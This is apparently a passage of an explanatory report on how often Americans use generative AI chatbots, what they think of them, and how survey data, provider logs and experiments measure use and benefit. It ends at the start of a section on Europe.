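# Generative AI in daily use: how often people use it, what they think of it, and how to measure who benefits

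## Use, opinion and benefit as three separate measurements

Generative AI is software that produces text, images or computer code on request. Its most common form is the chatbot, which responds within seconds to questions or instructions typed in ordinary language. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, made chatbots a mass product. Gemini from Google, Copilot from Microsoft and Claude from Anthropic do much the same things. All four use language models, which are very large statistical systems that their makers train first to predict the next word in an enormous body of writing and then to follow instructions. Because so many everyday tasks involve text, one chatbot can draft a complaint to a landlord, explain a blood test, translate a menu and find the fault in a spreadsheet formula.

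Public argument about generative AI usually runs together how much people use it, what they think of it and what they gain from it, but these questions have different answers. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew Research Center survey report (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that about half of American adults use chatbots. Four in ten expect AI to harm society over the next twenty years, and far fewer expect it to do good. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) compared Danish workers who had taken up chatbots with similar workers who had not, and ruled out an average effect on earnings larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT appeared. The number of users keeps rising despite the pessimism and the lack of a large effect on earnings, so neither use nor opinion can stand in for a measure of benefit.

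### Why a general-purpose tool is hard to evaluate

Generative AI has no single purpose, unlike a vaccine, which researchers test by giving it to some people and a dummy injection to others, then counting infections. Chad Syverson, a University of Chicago economist writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), a Washington think tank, considers generative AI plausibly the newest general-purpose technology. Such technologies, which include the combustion engine, electricity and the computer, have many applications across all sorts of production.

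The number of possible applications also makes measurement difficult in practice. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, use a US government catalogue that divides jobs into 2,040 detailed activities, too many to ask each respondent about. Instead, the researchers ask for each worker's occupation, show the ten most important activities in it, and ask which of the ten the worker does and which of those AI regularly helps with. Activities outside the ten go uncounted. Even a perfect measurement of one activity can't be generalized far. An employer who learns that a chatbot speeds up research reports has learned nothing about stocktaking. Any single figure for "the effect of AI on productivity" is an average over tasks, so it changes when the mix of tasks changes, even if the software stays the same.

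People also choose when to use AI. They use a chatbot where they expect it to help, so the tasks they do with AI differ to begin with from the tasks they do without it. If someone gives a chatbot the routine letters and writes the difficult ones alone, the chatbot letters will take less time, but they would have taken less time anyway. Experiments are meant to remove this bias, but participants' choices can bring it back. In a study by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, software developers submitted their own tasks and the researchers then barred AI on some of them. Some developers were less likely to finish the tasks where AI was barred, and one finished none of them. The unfinished tasks may well have been the ones where AI would have helped most, and METR concluded that its central estimate was probably a bad guide to the real effect.

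National statistics count mainly what someone buys, so they can miss output that nobody sells. A tenant who gets a deposit back with the help of a well-written letter has gained something that no company's revenue includes. In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, Goldschlag repeats a worry among economists that national income figures will understate AI's effect because households use it for work they do for themselves. Offices have a similar problem. An internal memo has no price, so the value of a better one shows up much later in the firm's sales, if at all.

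A careful trial can take a year to run and write up, and by then most users have moved on to a newer model.

### One worker, three correct answers

Ruth, an invented example, answers about two hundred customer letters a week for a water company. She uses a chatbot every working day to draft her replies. It saves her twenty minutes of writing a day, but she spends eight minutes checking that the drafts quote the right tariff. She gains twelve minutes, a little under 3% of a seven-and-a-half-hour day. She spends four of them on the backlog, which lets her answer two extra letters a week, and the other eight on a less hurried lunch. Ruth's son illustrates children's books and has lost commissions to image generators, and she thinks AI will do society a good deal of harm.

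A researcher who counts users, a pollster and an economist describe Ruth differently, and all three are correct. The researcher puts her in the top group, daily users. The pollster puts her among the pessimists. The economist, who measures output, finds a gain of 1%, but would need a very large sample to distinguish it from zero.

Ruth's colleague Martin, by contrast, opens a chatbot perhaps twice a year and thinks it's marvelous. Last spring it wrote him a small program that fills in the quarterly report to the regulator, which used to take him three days and now takes an hour. He barely registers in any count of use, but he saves about twice as much time over a year as Ruth.

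### Counting use

The adoption rate is the share of a group that uses the tool at all within a stated period, and it depends heavily on the period chosen. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed Korean workers for the Bank of Korea and separately counted those who had ever used generative AI for anything, those who had ever used it for work, and those who had used it for work in the past week. All three groups are "users", but each is smaller than the one before.

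Intensity of use is how much users use a tool, measured in days, hours or messages. Suppose all ten people in a law office each ask a chatbot one question a month, while two of the ten people in a design studio use one for half of every day and the rest never open it. Over a month, the adoption rate is 100% in the law office and 20% in the studio, but almost all the use is in the studio. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of the business version of ChatGPT, measures breadth of use as weekly users per employee and intensity as messages per weekly user.

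Both quantities can come from self-reports or usage logs. A self-report is what a person says about their own use or gains when asked. A usage log is a record of what people did, made by the software, the browser or the provider.

Self-reports cover everyone, including people who don't use AI, and every product. They also let researchers ask what people used AI for. But people forget, are not always truthful, and sometimes don't know they are using AI when it is built into other software, such as an email program that suggests the end of a sentence. Because of this last problem, Bick and colleagues treat their adoption rates as a lower bound.

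Logs don't depend on users' memories, but they lack context. Yin and Ogut (2026) point out in *Who Uses AI?* that a platform's records describe its users, who may look little like the workforce. The provider often does not know a user's occupation either, and Bick and colleagues show why that matters with the example of an economics professor who asks for help with data for a research project. Under the government catalogue, the request would count as research, but someone who sees only the chat would probably classify it as data analysis. Raw message counts also mislead. The number of chats about a task depends on how common the task is, what share of the people who do it use AI, and how many chats one instance takes, so a task can dominate a log simply because it needs a lot of back and forth. Logs also usually cover only what happens in the chat window, so they would not show whether Ruth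 sent the draft as it stood, rewrote it or threw it away.

People's accounts of their own chatbot use can differ from their chat histories. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of how people turn to chatbots with personal questions, found large discrepancies between how participants described their use and the chat histories they later donated.

Usage logs don't record opinions, so pollsters have to rely on self-reports, and the results depend a good deal on what they ask about. Gottfried and colleagues asked separately about AI's effect on society over the next twenty years, its effect on the respondent personally, and whether chatbots help or hurt the respondent's productivity. The same person could answer "harm" to the first question, "not sure" to the second and "helps a bit" to the third without contradiction.

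### The counterfactual

The benefit of a tool to a person is the difference between their outcome with it, Y(1), and their outcome without it, Y(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person at the same moment. For someone who uses the tool, the unobserved outcome, or counterfactual, is what would have happened without it. *The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of American banks, describes the same problem for firms. Researchers see each bank either having adopted AI or not, and have to construct the other case.

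Every estimate of benefit therefore needs a substitute for the missing term, and the methods differ mainly in where they get it. A survey researcher can ask Ruth how long her letters would have taken without AI, and she answers from memory and guesswork. Humlum and Vestergaard use other people, comparing how adopters' earnings changed after chatbots arrived with how non-adopters' earnings changed over the same months. This method, called difference-in-differences, works if the two groups' earnings would have moved in parallel had chatbots never appeared. An experimenter can assign the tool at random, so that the people without it resemble, on average, the people with it. This is the strongest of these designs, but it gives only an average effect. When each task happens only once, with AI or without it, randomisation cannot reveal the time saved on any particular task, as Lijo (2026) explains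 in *Counting the Bandages*.

"Without the tool" is also ambiguous, since it could mean with pen and paper, a search engine or last year's chatbot. A company deciding whether to upgrade its subscription needs a different baseline from a historian of technology, so each will calculate a different benefit from the same data.

Lijo has a further quarrel, about what belongs on each side of the subtraction. Two analysts get the same AI model and the same job, a one-page brief with figures from company filings that takes ninety minutes by hand. One of them checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other likes the look of the draft and sends it off after six. By the stopwatch, the careless analyst has saved half as much again as the careful one. Lijo's answer is to compare two whole ways of working, each followed until somebody uses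 the result, and to report two numbers together:

τ = 1 − E[T_A] / E[T_B]

δ = Pr(D_A = 1) − Pr(D_B = 1)

T_A and T_B are the worker's time with and without AI, E is the average over tasks, and D equals 1 when the finished piece contains an error that an independent check would find. τ is the share of the original time saved, and δ is the extra share of pieces that contain such an error. If a tool saves eighteen minutes a task but adds three faulty pieces in every hundred, it saves time overall only if correcting a fault takes less than 600 minutes (18 divided by 0.03). This seems the right approach, but it requires an audit of the finished work in both conditions, which few studies have.

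### From use to pay, profit or leisure

At work, the benefits of generative AI come in steps. A worker uses the tool and saves time, the saved time goes into more or better output, and that output raises the worker's pay or the employer's profit. The worker may instead keep the saved time as leisure.

Errors can enter at every step from use to benefit. Counts of use can be wrong because people misremember or fail to notice the AI in front of them, and a log covers only one product. Estimates of time saved depend on someone's guess at how long the job would have taken without the tool, which may be too high. A researcher converting time saved into output may count minutes that went on a longer lunch, or ignore mistakes that took up more of a colleague's time than the first worker saved. A researcher estimating the effect on pay may credit the chatbot with a raise that the kind of person who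 takes up chatbots would have got anyway. A firm that bought AI and reorganised itself in the same year cannot easily tell which change raised its profit. Leisure taken during paid hours appears in neither the payroll nor the accounts, so a study that relies on those records will count it as no gain.

Bick and colleagues give a formula for adding up the gains across an economy:

ΔY / Y = Σ ω_t · a_t · g_t

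The left side is the proportional rise in output. For each task t, ω_t is the task's share of all work, a_t is the adoption rate among the people who do it, and g_t is the proportional gain in output for those who use AI on it. If a task makes up 10% of work, 40% of the people who do it use AI, and AI raises their output on it by 25%, that task adds 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.25, or 1%, to total output. Adoption can't stand in for the gain, because if g_t is zero, AI adds nothing to output on that task even when everyone uses it.

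g_t is the least reliable of the three factors. Surveys can measure the other two directly, but g_t has to come from experiments on selected tasks or from workers' own estimates of time saved. Putting time savings straight into the formula means assuming that every saved minute turns into output. For Ruth, that would give a gain of nearly 3%, but her output of letters rose by 1%.

National productivity figures don't depend on asking people about AI, but Syverson explains why they are a poor early guide to its benefits. To get much out of a general-purpose technology, firms have to train people and redesign how they work. Standard accounts record the cost of that effort but don't count the improved organisation as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low in the early years and too high later, when the unrecorded investment starts to pay off. Based on earlier technologies, Syverson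 estimates that the understatement can last well over a decade.

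## How many people use chatbots, how often and for what

Researchers have much better evidence on how many people use generative AI than on how much it helps them. The best single source on the American public is the Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues, mainly because it uses a probability-based panel, a standing sample that Pew recruits by mailing invitations to randomly chosen home addresses instead of taking volunteers. Between February 17 and 23, 2026, 5,119 panel members answered, nearly all of them online, for a margin of error of plus or minus 1.6 percentage points. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), a smaller survey from March, uses a panel that the polling company Ipsos also recruits from randomly chosen addresses.

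That margin covers only random sampling error. Of the panel members Pew approached for this survey, 87% took part, but most people invited to join the panel never do, and many who join eventually leave. Counting all of these people, the response rate is 3%. Pew weights the answers so that the sample matches the population on age, education, voting and how often people go online. If people who join survey panels are also quicker to try new software than otherwise similar neighbours, this weighting won't correct the resulting bias.

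Pew asked whether people ever use a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", and 49% said yes. It then asked those users how often.

| How often | All adults | Users only |
|---|---|---|
| Almost constantly | 4% | 8% |
| Several times a day | 12% | 25% |
| About once a day | 8% | 16% |
| Several times a week | 10% | 20% |
| Less often | 15% | 31% |
| Never | 51% | |

About a quarter of adults (24%) use chatbots daily. The share who use them at all has risen 16 points, from 33% in August 2024 to 49%. If anything, this understates the growth, because the earlier question asked whether people had *ever used* a chatbot, which included those who had tried one and given up. The newer question asks about current use. ChatGPT use rose from 18% of adults in July 2023 to 44% in February 2026, with the same change of wording.

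Chatbot use varies most by age. Two-thirds of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those aged 65 and over. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) puts daily use at 31% among people under 30 and 34% among those aged 30 to 49, a gap well within sampling error. Daily use falls to 19% among those aged 50 to 64 and 7% among those 65 and over. Use also rises with income, from 41% of lower-income adults to 66% of upper-income adults. Men and women are now about equally likely to use chatbots at all (50% and 47%), but 27% of men use them every day, compared with 20% of women.

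Searching for information is the most common use of chatbots, at 42% of all adults. Among adults with jobs, 38% use chatbots for tasks at work. About a quarter of adults use them for fun, and about as many use them to make or edit images and videos. 20% have sought medical advice from chatbots, and 13% get news from them. One in ten adults uses them for emotional support, and 4% for companionship.

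Pew also asked non-users whether they would start within a year, and 20% thought it at least somewhat likely. If all of them started and no current users stopped, the adoption rate would reach about 59%. Most of the others don't plan to start, though they may change their minds.

### Use at work

The polling company Gallup asks employees how often they use AI in their role. Its samples are large (23,717 employees in the February 2026 wave) and come from a probability-based panel. In 2023, when Gallup first asked, 21% used AI at work at least a few times a year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In the most recent wave, from August 2026, the figure was 53%, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Figures for the quarters in between come mostly from three Gallup articles by Andy Kemp: *AI Use at Work Rises*, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (2026) and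 *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (2026).

| Gallup wave | A few times a year or more | A few times a week or more | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd quarter 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| 3rd quarter 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| 4th quarter 2025 | 46% | about 25% | 12% |
| 1st quarter 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| 2nd quarter 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% |
| 3rd quarter 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

Growth in the first column has slowed, from ten points over the first three quarters shown to three points over the last two. Daily use has kept rising by a point or two a quarter, so daily users have gone from a fifth of all workplace users to 30%. Daily use also varies widely by industry. Gallup finds that 44% of employees in technology use AI daily, compared with 29% in finance, 24% in professional services and at most 17% in any other industry it tracks.

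Kemp found in the second quarter of 2026 that writing and editing was the most common use of AI at work, at 51% of AI users, just ahead of search and research at 49%. Only 16% used AI for help with code. People who used AI a few times a week or more were more likely than less frequent users to use it for coding (22% against 8%) or to automate a process (21% against 8%).

The Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64, asks only about generative AI, unlike Gallup's survey. It asks respondents with jobs separately about use for work and use outside it. In the second quarter of 2026, 45.2% of workers used generative AI for their jobs (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). Use outside work was more common, at 54.8% of all adults in the age range, up from 45.9% a year earlier (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026,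 *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*). In May 2026, 62% used generative AI either for work or outside it, up from 45% in August 2024.

The work series began at 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024, fell to 31.0% in the next quarter and did not pass its starting point until the spring of 2025. Nearly all of its growth has come since then.

Gallup's figure is about seven points higher than the Real-Time Population Survey's for the same quarter, but the two have risen at a similar pace. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, Gallup's rose by twelve points and the Real-Time Population Survey's by ten. Because the surveys use different samples and questions, they are unlikely to have the same error in their trends, so the growth is probably real even if the level is uncertain.

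### Many occupations, few tasks

A worker who uses AI for one email a month and a worker who uses it all day both count as users at work. Bick and colleagues have done the most to separate them. They pooled nearly 14,000 workers from the four quarterly waves between August 2025 and May 2026 and calculated adoption rates for occupations and tasks. An occupation's rate is the share of its workers who use AI for their jobs. A task's rate is the share of people doing that task who use AI for it.

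| Adoption rate | Share of occupations | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20% | more than 80% | more than 40% |
| Above 50% | 40% | under 3% |
| Above 70% | 16% | none |

AI has reached almost every kind of job, but there is hardly any task for which most people use it. Bick and colleagues call this pattern widespread but shallow.

Among computer and information research scientists, 87.3% use AI, but no single task gets above 70%, because people use AI for different tasks. Suppose an office has ten people who all do the same ten tasks. Nine of them use AI for three tasks each, but not all for the same three. The occupation's adoption rate is 90%, but AI is used in only 27 of the 100 combinations of person and task, so the average task has an adoption rate of 27%. Bick and colleagues found roughly this pattern in the occupations at the top of their list, where nearly everyone uses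 AI.

Some of the shallowness comes from how the questions are worded. A worker counts towards the occupation's rate by using AI for the job at all, but counts towards a task's rate only if AI *regularly* helps with that task. Someone who occasionally asks a chatbot to tidy up a report raises only the first rate. A looser question about tasks would give higher task rates, but it's unlikely to close a gap this large.

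AI use was highest for reading documents for technical information (61.3%), preparing research reports (60.7%) and analysing data for trends (57.5%). Among occupations, it was lowest for animal caretakers (5.3%), followed by receptionists (7.6%). Nobody in the sample used AI for driving trucks or presenting menus to customers.

Before surveys like this existed, economists had to rely on exposure scores, which are estimates of how much of a job AI could do in principle. Some of these scores explain about half of the variation in adoption across occupations and tasks, which is respectable. The misses are instructive, though. Exposure scores predicted that 61% of medical secretaries would use AI, and 16.8% do, probably because they handle sensitive records. Laundry and dry-cleaning workers, on the other hand, adopt it at 49.0%, about twice the prediction. (A sample of 14,000 can't contain many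 laundry workers, so that figure deserves a wide margin.)

Exposure scores are poor at predicting which individuals use AI, since most occupations contain both users and non-users. Age, education and sex don't explain much of the difference either. Experience explains more. Workers who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than less experienced users who do similar work. Bick and colleagues take this as a sign that learning to use AI takes effort, and that people apply what they learn in one setting to others. That seems plausible, but people who kept using AI for six months may also be the ones it suited from the start.

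### What the providers' records add

Companies that run chatbots can measure how often people use them from their own records, without a survey. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's first large study of its own records, found that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* put the number of users above one billion.

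OpenAI now updates the study regularly under the name Signals. It samples messages from each month and weights them so that each day counts in proportion to its traffic. Software removes identifying details, and a language model then answers a fixed set of questions about each message. No researcher reads the messages. The model classifies a message as work use if it seems "likely to be related to doing some work/employment". OpenAI gives it a request to rewrite an HR complaint as the example of work use and a question about whether ice reduces pimples as the example of private use.

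David Deming, who worked on the 2025 study and the Real-Time Population Survey, explained in his newsletter, Forklightning, why chatbot messages are hard to classify. A single message often makes no sense alone, but classifying whole conversations would not work either, because some people cover many unrelated topics in one long conversation. As a compromise, the team had a model classify one message at a time and showed it the ten before it. They checked the results against human judgments on messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The model knew nothing about the user's job or education. Deming calls the process more art than science. Many messages would be hard for a human to classify too, since a question about train times to Leeds could come from a sales rep or a football fan.

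Before publishing, OpenAI adds random noise to protect privacy. To report the share of messages from people with typically masculine first names, for example, it calculates

share = (M + Z₁) / ((M + Z₁) + (F + Z₂))

where M and F are the weighted counts of messages from people with masculine and feminine names, and Z₁ and Z₂ are random draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. The noise makes it very hard for anyone to work out from the published figures whether a particular message was in the sample. It hardly moves a worldwide share. It can matter for one topic in one small state, where the counts are low to begin with.

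The latest release, from October 26, 2026, is based on a million messages a month from adults' personal accounts. Luis Rijo, who writes the trade publication PPC Land, examined the files. His article *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (2026) reports that the share of requests that were for work fell by more than a third in 27 months. His *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026) breaks requests down by topic.

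| Share of ChatGPT messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Technical help (code, maths, data) | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |

OpenAI enlarged the sample for this release and recalculated the earlier months, so these figures aren't comparable with those from the older study, which put non-work messages at 73% of the total by mid-2025. The new figure for September 2026 is 67.8%, but the apparent shift back towards work use may come from the change of sample alone.

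A falling work share also doesn't mean that people use chatbots less at work. Deming writes that in the year the 2025 study covers, the number of work messages grew by a factor of 3.4 and the number of private messages by a factor of 8. Most of the growth in private use came from people who already had accounts.

Much work use has also moved out of the sample. OpenAI leaves out business accounts and Codex, its agent for writing software, and concedes that the data probably understate use at work. When an employer buys a business subscription, the staff's work messages drop out of these figures while their private ones stay. The effect could be large, since the share of employees who say their organisation has integrated AI tools rose from 41% to 47% in a single quarter of 2026, according to Kemp. Some programming has probably also moved out of the sample to Codex, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT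 adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) acknowledges. Surveys are the better guide to whether people use AI more at work, and they show steady growth over the same period.

Logs and surveys also count different things. In Pew's survey, 20% of chatbot users turn to them for emotional support or advice. In the 2025 ChatGPT study, relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. Both can be true, because a person who once asked a chatbot how to make up with a sister counts fully in the survey but adds only a few messages to a log of billions. Similarly, writing is the most common work use in Gallup's survey, where people tick everything they use AI for, but making decisions is the most common among Americans' work requests to ChatGPT, at about one in five.

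Even two providers' logs may not be comparable. In 2025 the Anthropic Economic Index, Anthropic's own analysis of Claude chats, reported a rise in conversations where users hand over a whole task, while the ChatGPT study found people moving towards asking for information and advice. Deming attributes the difference to the two teams giving their classifiers different instructions, and to Anthropic counting only messages that match a job task. People are more than twice as likely to want a finished piece of work from ChatGPT when they use it for their job as when they don't, so a log that leaves out non-work messages will contain a larger share of delegation. Claude's American users are also a small group, at 6% of adults in Pew's survey.

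Company records also count accounts rather than people. Someone who uses a private ChatGPT account, a business one and Gemini appears as three users in two companies' records, while a couple who share a login appear as one. OpenAI does not ask about gender and infers it from first names. It leaves out people who have deleted their accounts or refused to let it train on their messages, and they may well use chatbots differently from others. Inferring occupations from messages would also work badly, because Chin and Richmond (2026) found in *Work at the Frontier* that 43.5% of the work messages that point to a particular occupation concern a task that traditionally belongs to an occupation other than the user's.

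None of these records includes the half of American adults who never use a chatbot, or what users do with the answers.

### The occasional user

The most common answer among Pew's chatbot users was that they use chatbots less often than several times a week (31%). Together with those who use chatbots several times a week, they make up 25% of all adults, while daily users make up 24%. That is a statistical tie, so a chatbot user is about as likely to be an occasional user as a daily one.

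Infrequent users send very few of the messages in chatbot logs. If, for illustration, Pew's five groups sent 200, 60, 15, 8 and 1 messages a week, from the most frequent users to the least, the daily users would send about 95% of all messages and the other half of the users about 5%. A study of a million messages would then cover almost only daily users, however carefully the provider drew the sample.

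Counts of active users also miss many occasional users. OpenAI counts someone as a weekly user if they sent a message in the seven days before the start of the month, according to its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). A person who uses ChatGPT on two random days a month has about a 42% chance of being counted. The same publication reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first, but this figure leaves out anyone who sent nothing in the first 28 days. The sample also starts with accounts from mid-October 2025 and ends in May 2026, so only people who joined in the first weeks of that period could be followed for six months.

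Gallup's table shows how many employees use AI at work, and how many use it at least a few times a week. The difference between the two, the share of occasional users, was 21% in both the second quarter of 2025 and August 2026, and it hardly changed in between. Over the same period, the share of frequent users rose from 19% to 32%. Either occasional users became frequent users and new users replaced them, or new users went straight to frequent use and the occasional users stayed as they were. The finding that experienced workers use AI for more of their tasks fits the first explanation better, but only a survey that followed the same people from quarter to quarter could show which is right.

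## Why surveys disagree about how many people use AI

In late February 2026, 24% of American adults told Pew that they use chatbots at least once a day. A poll that Ipsos conducted for the research group Epoch AI, starting on March 3, eight days after Pew finished, found a much lower share using AI almost every day. Of the people who had used AI in the past week, 16% had used it on six or seven days, which is 8% of all adults (Ipsos, 2026). *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (Edelman, 2026) reports that the share of all adults using AI that often had reached 19% by August.

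The gap between the Pew and Ipsos polls can't be a real change in use, because two-thirds of America's daily users would have had to stop within a week. Chance doesn't explain it either, since the margins of error are 1.6 points for Pew and 2.2 for Ipsos.

Epoch AI's survey included people who use chatbots only in their jobs, so leaving them out can't be why its results differ from those of other surveys. Ipsos asked everyone who had used AI in the past week, for any purpose, on how many days they had used it. In a separate question, 46% of users with jobs said they used AI mostly for personal things, 26% mostly for work and 25% about equally for both. Some pollsters measure personal and work use separately. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) reports that in November 2025, 21% used AI daily in their personal lives and 23% used it daily at work. Adding those figures together would count many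 people twice.

### Habits and days

Pew asked users how often they use a chatbot, with answers from "almost constantly" to "less often", which people choose between by describing a habit. Ipsos asked how many days they used it in one particular week and offered three answers: one day, two to five days, or six to seven.

An office worker who opens a chatbot every working morning will tell Pew "about once a day" and Ipsos "five days". The Ipsos answer puts the worker in the same group as someone who used AI twice. That middle group contains 49% of users, or about a quarter of all adults.

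Even people who use AI at weekends often fall outside the top group. Someone who uses a chatbot on a random 80% of days averages 5.6 days a week and could fairly say they use it "about once a day", but they reach six days in only 58% of weeks.

The threefold difference between the Ipsos and Pew polls mostly disappears if one converts both results into the share of adults who use AI on an average day. For Ipsos, if the middle group uses AI 3.5 days a week and the top group 6.5, the average user uses it on 3.1 days a week, or 44% of days. Half of adults are users, so about 22% of adults use AI on an average day. For Pew, the share is about 30% if daily users use AI every day, "several times a week" means 3.5 days, and "less often" means one day a fortnight. It drops to 23% if Pew's daily users actually use AI five days a week, so the remaining gap depends on how literally people meant "once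 a day".

In Pew's survey, 16% of adults say they usually use chatbots several times a day or more. Ipsos asked users about the day in the past week when they used AI most, and 38% of them, or 19% of all adults, used it several times or relied on it heavily that day. The similarity of the two shares suggests that a fair number of the Pew respondents who gave that answer were thinking of a busier day rather than a typical one.

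Surveys of work show a similar gap. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that in November 2025, 12% of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey had used generative AI daily in the previous week. NORC got its 23% in the same month by asking how often people use AI at their workplace. But the wording can't fully explain the gap, because Gallup also asks how often people use AI, and it found 12% for that quarter. The answer options may also matter. NORC reports four groups (daily, weekly, occasional and never), with no group between daily and weekly for people who use AI three or four days a week, while Gallup has one.

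The rise from 8% to 19% between March and August is harder to judge. Many users were just below the six-day threshold in March, so a modest increase in weekend use could double the top group. Gallup's figure for daily use at work rose by only three points over roughly the same months. The group of people interviewed can also change between polls. In July, Ipsos screened 1,747 adults for Epoch AI and kept only the 1,103 with jobs and usable answers (Ipsos, 2026). It published the results in August as the "August 2026 poll". Figures from that poll are not directly comparable with the March figures for all adults.

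### What counts as AI

The gap is even larger between two questions in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026). In that survey, 51% of adults said they "interact with" artificial intelligence at least once a day, more than double the 24% who use chatbots daily. The same people answered both questions in the same week. But a person can interact with AI through a search engine or a doorbell camera, and 60% said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results.

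Epoch AI's definition falls somewhere between the two. Ipsos showed people a list of services and asked which they had used in the past week, and 50% ticked at least one. Pew found that 49% *ever* use a chatbot. Weekly use should be lower than use at any time, and it is for individual services, at 31% against 44% for ChatGPT, 21% against 24% for Gemini and 3% against 6% for Claude.

The totals match because some people who wouldn't say they use a chatbot still tick a product on the list. Ipsos asked those who had ticked Gemini how they reached it, allowing more than one answer. Of these, 47% had seen an AI summary in ordinary Google results, and only 39% had gone to Gemini itself and typed a question. Similarly, 61% of Copilot users had used it inside another Microsoft product such as Word, and 55% of Meta AI users had used it inside WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook or Messenger.

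Listing tasks reminds people of their AI use in much the same way. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (April 2026), 60% of adult citizens said they had used AI to look up the answer to a question. That is higher than Pew's figure for using chatbots at all.

### Breaks in a series

Growth figures are less reliable when the survey question changes. Between 2024 and 2026, Pew Research Center switched from asking about past chatbot use to asking about current use, and it also changed whom it asked. In 2024 it asked only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots, and counted the other 28% as non-users. In 2026 it asked everyone, including the 13% who had heard nothing about them. The old filter would miss people who used ChatGPT without knowing that it was a chatbot, so it makes the growth look slightly too large, while the old question about past use makes it look too small. Nobody knows the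 size of either effect. In their chart of ChatGPT use, Gottfried and colleagues use a dotted line to mark where the old and new data join.

Epoch AI changed its questions in October 2026, when it began a monthly tracker. It replaced "past week" with "past 7 days", which is clearer, since on a Wednesday "the past week" could mean the one that ended on Sunday. The top answer for days of use is now "5 or more days", which is better because it includes office workers who use AI every weekday. But October's top group can't continue the earlier series, which ran from 8% to 19%. Joining the two would show a surge in heavy use, partly because the new group includes people who had used AI five days a week all along.

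In November 2025, the Census Bureau changed the AI question in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which collects about 20,000 responses from firms every two weeks. The survey previously asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The new question covers AI in any business function. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that the adoption rate immediately rose from about 10% to 17%.

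In Allen's breakdown of the jump by industry, measured adoption rose 47% in professional services such as law and consulting, and 159% in manufacturing. That makes sense, because a consultant who drafts a report with AI is producing the service the firm sells, while a furniture maker is more likely to use AI for the catalogue or the accounts.

A pollster can measure the effect of new wording by asking, for one round, a random half of the sample the old question and the other half the new one. Without that overlap, readers have to guess how much of a jump in reported use is real.

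### Firms, workers and workplaces

At the end of 2025, about 18% of American firms used AI, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Allen takes these figures, in order, from the Census Bureau's survey, the Real-Time Population Survey and the Survey of Business Uncertainty, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta questions senior executives. A small invented economy, with one firm of 300 staff and nine firms of ten staff each, shows how these seemingly contradictory figures can all be true.

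| Firms | Staff | Has the firm adopted AI? | Staff who use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large firm | 300 | Yes | 150 |
| One small firm | 10 | Yes | 4 |
| Eight small firms | 80 | No | 6 |
| All ten firms | 390 | 2 of 10 | 160 |

Two of the ten firms have adopted AI, or 20%. Of the 390 workers, 160 use it, or 41%. The two adopting firms employ 310 people, or 79% of the workforce. The six users in the eight small firms have private accounts that their employers don't know about, so they appear only in the survey of workers.

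These rates also change differently when a firm gives up AI. The firm rate halves to 10% whichever of the two adopters stops. If the small adopter and its four users stop, the worker rate falls only to 40% and the workforce rate to 77%. If the large firm and its 150 users stop, both fall below 3%.

The real American economy is almost as lopsided. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms and employ 27% of workers, while the 0.9% of firms with 250 or more employ 56%. Large firms also adopt AI more often. Firms with fewer than 50 employees provide 90% of responses to the Census survey, close to their share of all firms, but 38% of responses to the Atlanta Fed's survey.

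Allen recommends the Census figure for the share of businesses using AI, the Real-Time Population Survey for the share of workers using it, and the executives' figure as an upper limit on access to AI at work. That seems right, with two reservations. About a tenth of those who answer the Census survey don't know whether their firm uses AI. And the executives' figure of 78% covers all kinds of AI, including software much older than chatbots. For language models alone, it is 54%, not far above the 41% figure for workers.

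Some surveys ask about households rather than individuals. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026) cites a Census Bureau survey from June 2025 in which 57% of adults said that someone in their household had used AI in the past two months. The article's opening line gives this as the share of Americans who have used AI, though the 57% would also include a grandmother who doesn't use AI but lives with a grandson who does his homework with ChatGPT.

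The base of a percentage can mislead in the same way. Ipsos' *Generative AI use is getting more mainstream in America* bases its measure of frequent use only on people who had said they were familiar with AI tools, which leaves out many of those least likely to use them.

### Europe ahead and behind

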